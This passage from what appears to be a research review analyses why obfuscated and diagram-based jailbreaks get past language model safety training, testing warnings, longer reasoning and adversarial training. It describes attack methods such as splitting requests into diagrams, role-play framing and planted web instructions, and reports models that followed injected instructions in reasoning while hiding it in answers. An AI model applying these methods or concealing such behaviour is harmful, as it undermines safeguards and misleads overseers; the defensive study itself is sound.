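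Success fell by 25 points on GPT-4o and GPT-5, by 20 on Claude 4 Sonnet and by 10 on GPT-5-mini. It fell by 5 points, or one request, on each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the six models, successes fell from 110 to 92 out of 120, a reduction of about 16%. In the toy calculation, a warning has an effect of this size when only one or two steps remain for the check.

That resemblance only weakly supports the third prediction, because the prediction compares light load with heavy load and Luo and colleagues report the safety prompt's effect only on diagrams. If the prompt also cut success by 16% on the same requests in plain text, load would not explain why its effect is weak. The prompt also goes beyond a warning by asking for a summary and a judgement before the answer, much as Song and colleagues' sequence does.

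Two differences may explain why Luo and colleagues' prompt barely reduced jailbreaks while the other prompt nearly eliminated them. Luo and colleagues' prompt asks for a brief summary rather than an exact transcript, and a summary of a diagram in a role-play setting may sound innocent. The diagrams also break the request into fragments, whereas low resolution only hides its letters, so reading them restores the request. Even an exact transcript of a diagram would leave the model to infer the harmful aim, and Fu and colleagues found that models refuse far less often when they have to infer an aim than when someone states it.

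Luo and colleagues instead propose that interpreting a diagram draws attention away from the safety instructions. In two small open models, the share of attention on those instructions dropped sharply when the input contained a complex diagram. But attention weights always add up to 1, so a large image can lower the share for everything else without overloading the model. The same measurements also include a counterexample, since attention to the safety instructions fell nearly to zero in Llama 3.2 11B, yet the diagrams succeeded on that model only 16% of the time.

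Research on people gives the third prediction some support. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined studies in which researchers warned people that a persuasive message was coming. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the warned and unwarned groups in standard deviations, and a negative value means the warning made people more resistant.

| Condition | Studies | Effect of warning ($d$) |
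|---|---|---|
| Message followed the warning | 17 | −0.38 |
| People listed their thoughts in between | 3 | −0.64 |
| A filler task distracted people in between | 3 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Topic affected people directly and soon | 6 | −0.92 |
| Topic did not | 6 | −0.01 |

A warning seems to work by making people think, and it does little when they have no opportunity or reason to think. Warnings that named the topic worked about as well as warnings that only announced an attempt to persuade.

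The distraction in these studies came between the warning and the message, while people were preparing their objections. In the jailbreak experiments, the load comes with the request. A forewarned person also has minutes to rehearse a reply silently, and a model has no equivalent unless it writes something between the warning and the request. The human results therefore support the general idea that a warning's effect depends on the thinking that follows it, but they don't test whether a warning works when the distraction comes during the message.

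### Longer reasoning

The best evidence on the fourth prediction comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which varied how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned and measured how often attacks succeeded. The models received no extra training against the attacks and no warning that one might be coming.

Many of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer, and on these, attack success fell as reasoning increased, in many cases towards zero. In one task, the model was told to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a passage meant to make it give a different number. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

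The results for harmful requests were less consistent. When an attacking program kept rewriting the requests, more reasoning did not always reduce its success. Zaremba and colleagues found that the program often arrived at a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking its rules. They compare the model to a judge and its safety rules to the law. More time helps the judge decide better, but it doesn't close a loophole in the law. This failure has no obvious connection to distraction, since a fully attentive judge would have the same difficulty.

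Extra reasoning also helps little when it is about the wrong task. When Zhang and colleagues inserted competition mathematics into a knowledge test, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length about the mathematics instead of the test questions. Its average output grew from 941 tokens to 4,928 and its accuracy fell sharply, while the output of the more robust Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed about the same length. The test questions were harmless, so the experiment supports the prediction only by analogy.

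Zhang and colleagues also found that some models followed the inserted instructions in their reasoning but hid this in their final answers. Researchers therefore have to read the extra reasoning to learn what it was about, rather than rely on the answer or the token count.

The effect of longer reasoning also depends on whether attackers can see it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer. But when the intermediate steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that every step is another chance to write something harmful. If each step had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance would be 26% over 30 steps and 95% over 300. A model can devote all its reasoning to the request and finally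 refuse it, but still give the attacker the harmful content in its reasoning.

In people, extra time seems to undo some of the effects of distraction. Albarracin and Wyer's third experiment repeated the first with 164 other students, but gave them ten minutes with the newsletter instead of five. Distraction no longer reduced the influence of strong and weak arguments on the students' attitudes. Students who could concentrate also drew more on their prior knowledge of examinations, which was the source of most objections.

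With the extra time, distracted students could weigh the arguments, but they still relied on their mood more than other students did. The evidence for the effect of time comes from comparing two separate experiments, and students were not randomly assigned to five or ten minutes. If the result carries over to models, longer reasoning might restore a model's use of its safety rules without removing the influence of a role-play frame. This is speculative, because a frame and a mood have little in common except that both are cues outside the content of the message.

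### Reasoning improves reading as well as checking

Each of these repairs could also make attacks more effective, because the reasoning that helps a model check a request also helps it understand the request. Song and colleagues' sequence improved answers to harmless questions about documents, presumably because the models read them more carefully. The Claude models that reasoned best lost the least ability when jailbroken.

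Luo and colleagues found the same tension with their diagrams, which jailbroke a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL 95% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter version 57% of the time. They argue that the smaller models never process the diagram deeply enough to become overloaded, so they fall back on their safety training. A simpler possibility is that small models often can't follow the diagram. Claude 4 Sonnet may have had some trouble following the diagrams too. When the researchers cut them to ten parts or fewer, the success rate on Claude rose from 80% to 100%, even though the diagrams were easier to process.

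With $c$ for comprehension and $s$ for refusal of an understood request, as before, better reasoning lowers the success rate only if

$$\frac{1-s_{new}}{1-s_{old}} < \frac{c_{old}}{c_{new}}$$

Suppose a model understands 20% of heavily encoded requests and refuses half of those, so that 10% of requests succeed. If better reasoning raised comprehension to 90%, the model would have to refuse about 89% of the requests it understood to keep the success rate from rising. If it refused 80%, up from 50%, the success rate would still rise to 18%. For requests the model already understands perfectly, any increase in refusal lowers the success rate.

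The balance can also change as a model reasons. Suppose that after $N$ steps comprehension is $1-0.7^N$, the chance that the model has not refused is $0.9^N$, and the attack's chance of success is the product of the two. Success is then 27% after one step, 50% after four and 4% after thirty. Comprehension and scrutiny both improve at every step, but comprehension improves faster at the start. Zaremba and colleagues saw something like this in a few of their tests, where attacks succeeded more often with a little more reasoning, then less often as reasoning increased further. They attribute the initial rise to a model needing some minimum of computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

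A better score on a reasoning test, or even a higher refusal rate on plain requests, therefore doesn't show that a model has become safer against obfuscation. To test that, a developer has to measure comprehension and refusal on obfuscated requests at several amounts of reasoning, and check how often the model refuses harmless requests in the same form.

### Training on the unfamiliar form instead

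Someone who favours the mismatched generalization explanation could reply that none of this requires deliberation. If models fail on degraded images because refusal training never included any, the simplest fix is to include some. The model would then refuse at once, without doubling the length of its outputs. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this reply, since further training on examples with inserted problems improved robustness by more than 50 points on difficult cases.

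The usual objection is that developers don't know which forms to include. Training against attacks in advance means solving

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of transformations that leave the correct response $y$ unchanged, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Training finds the model that does best against the worst transformation in the set, with no guarantee for transformations outside it. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to "whack-a-mole", where developers train against known attacks while attackers look for new ones. A developer could cover low resolution thoroughly because it is a single form, but Huang and colleagues' encodings are random, and there are far too many to list.

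Deliberation has an advantage in principle, because once a model has written out a decoded request, it can apply the same rules as it would to a plain one. OpenAI reports that its method generalises strongly to situations outside the training data. But the model still has to decode the request and then check it against the rules, and both steps may depend on training with similar inputs.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that the two approaches work best together. Its hypothesis is that extra reasoning adds more robustness the closer the parts of an attacked input are to the training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most from reasoning, and differences in model size didn't explain this. Zaremba and colleagues had found a benefit from extra reasoning, but it faded when attackers could use images or had access to the model's gradients, which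 show how to adjust an input. In those cases, light training on attacked inputs made extra reasoning more helpful.

If this is right, deliberation alone will be weakest on the least familiar inputs, where it is most needed. A direct test of the reply would need four copies of one model: one with ordinary refusal training, one with added examples in unfamiliar forms, one with deliberative training on plain requests, and one with both the added examples and the deliberative training. The important comparison is on forms that none of the copies has seen. If the second copy refuses these as reliably as the fourth, deliberation is unnecessary. If the second copy does well only on the forms it practised, developers will need some way to check a request after the model has decoded it.
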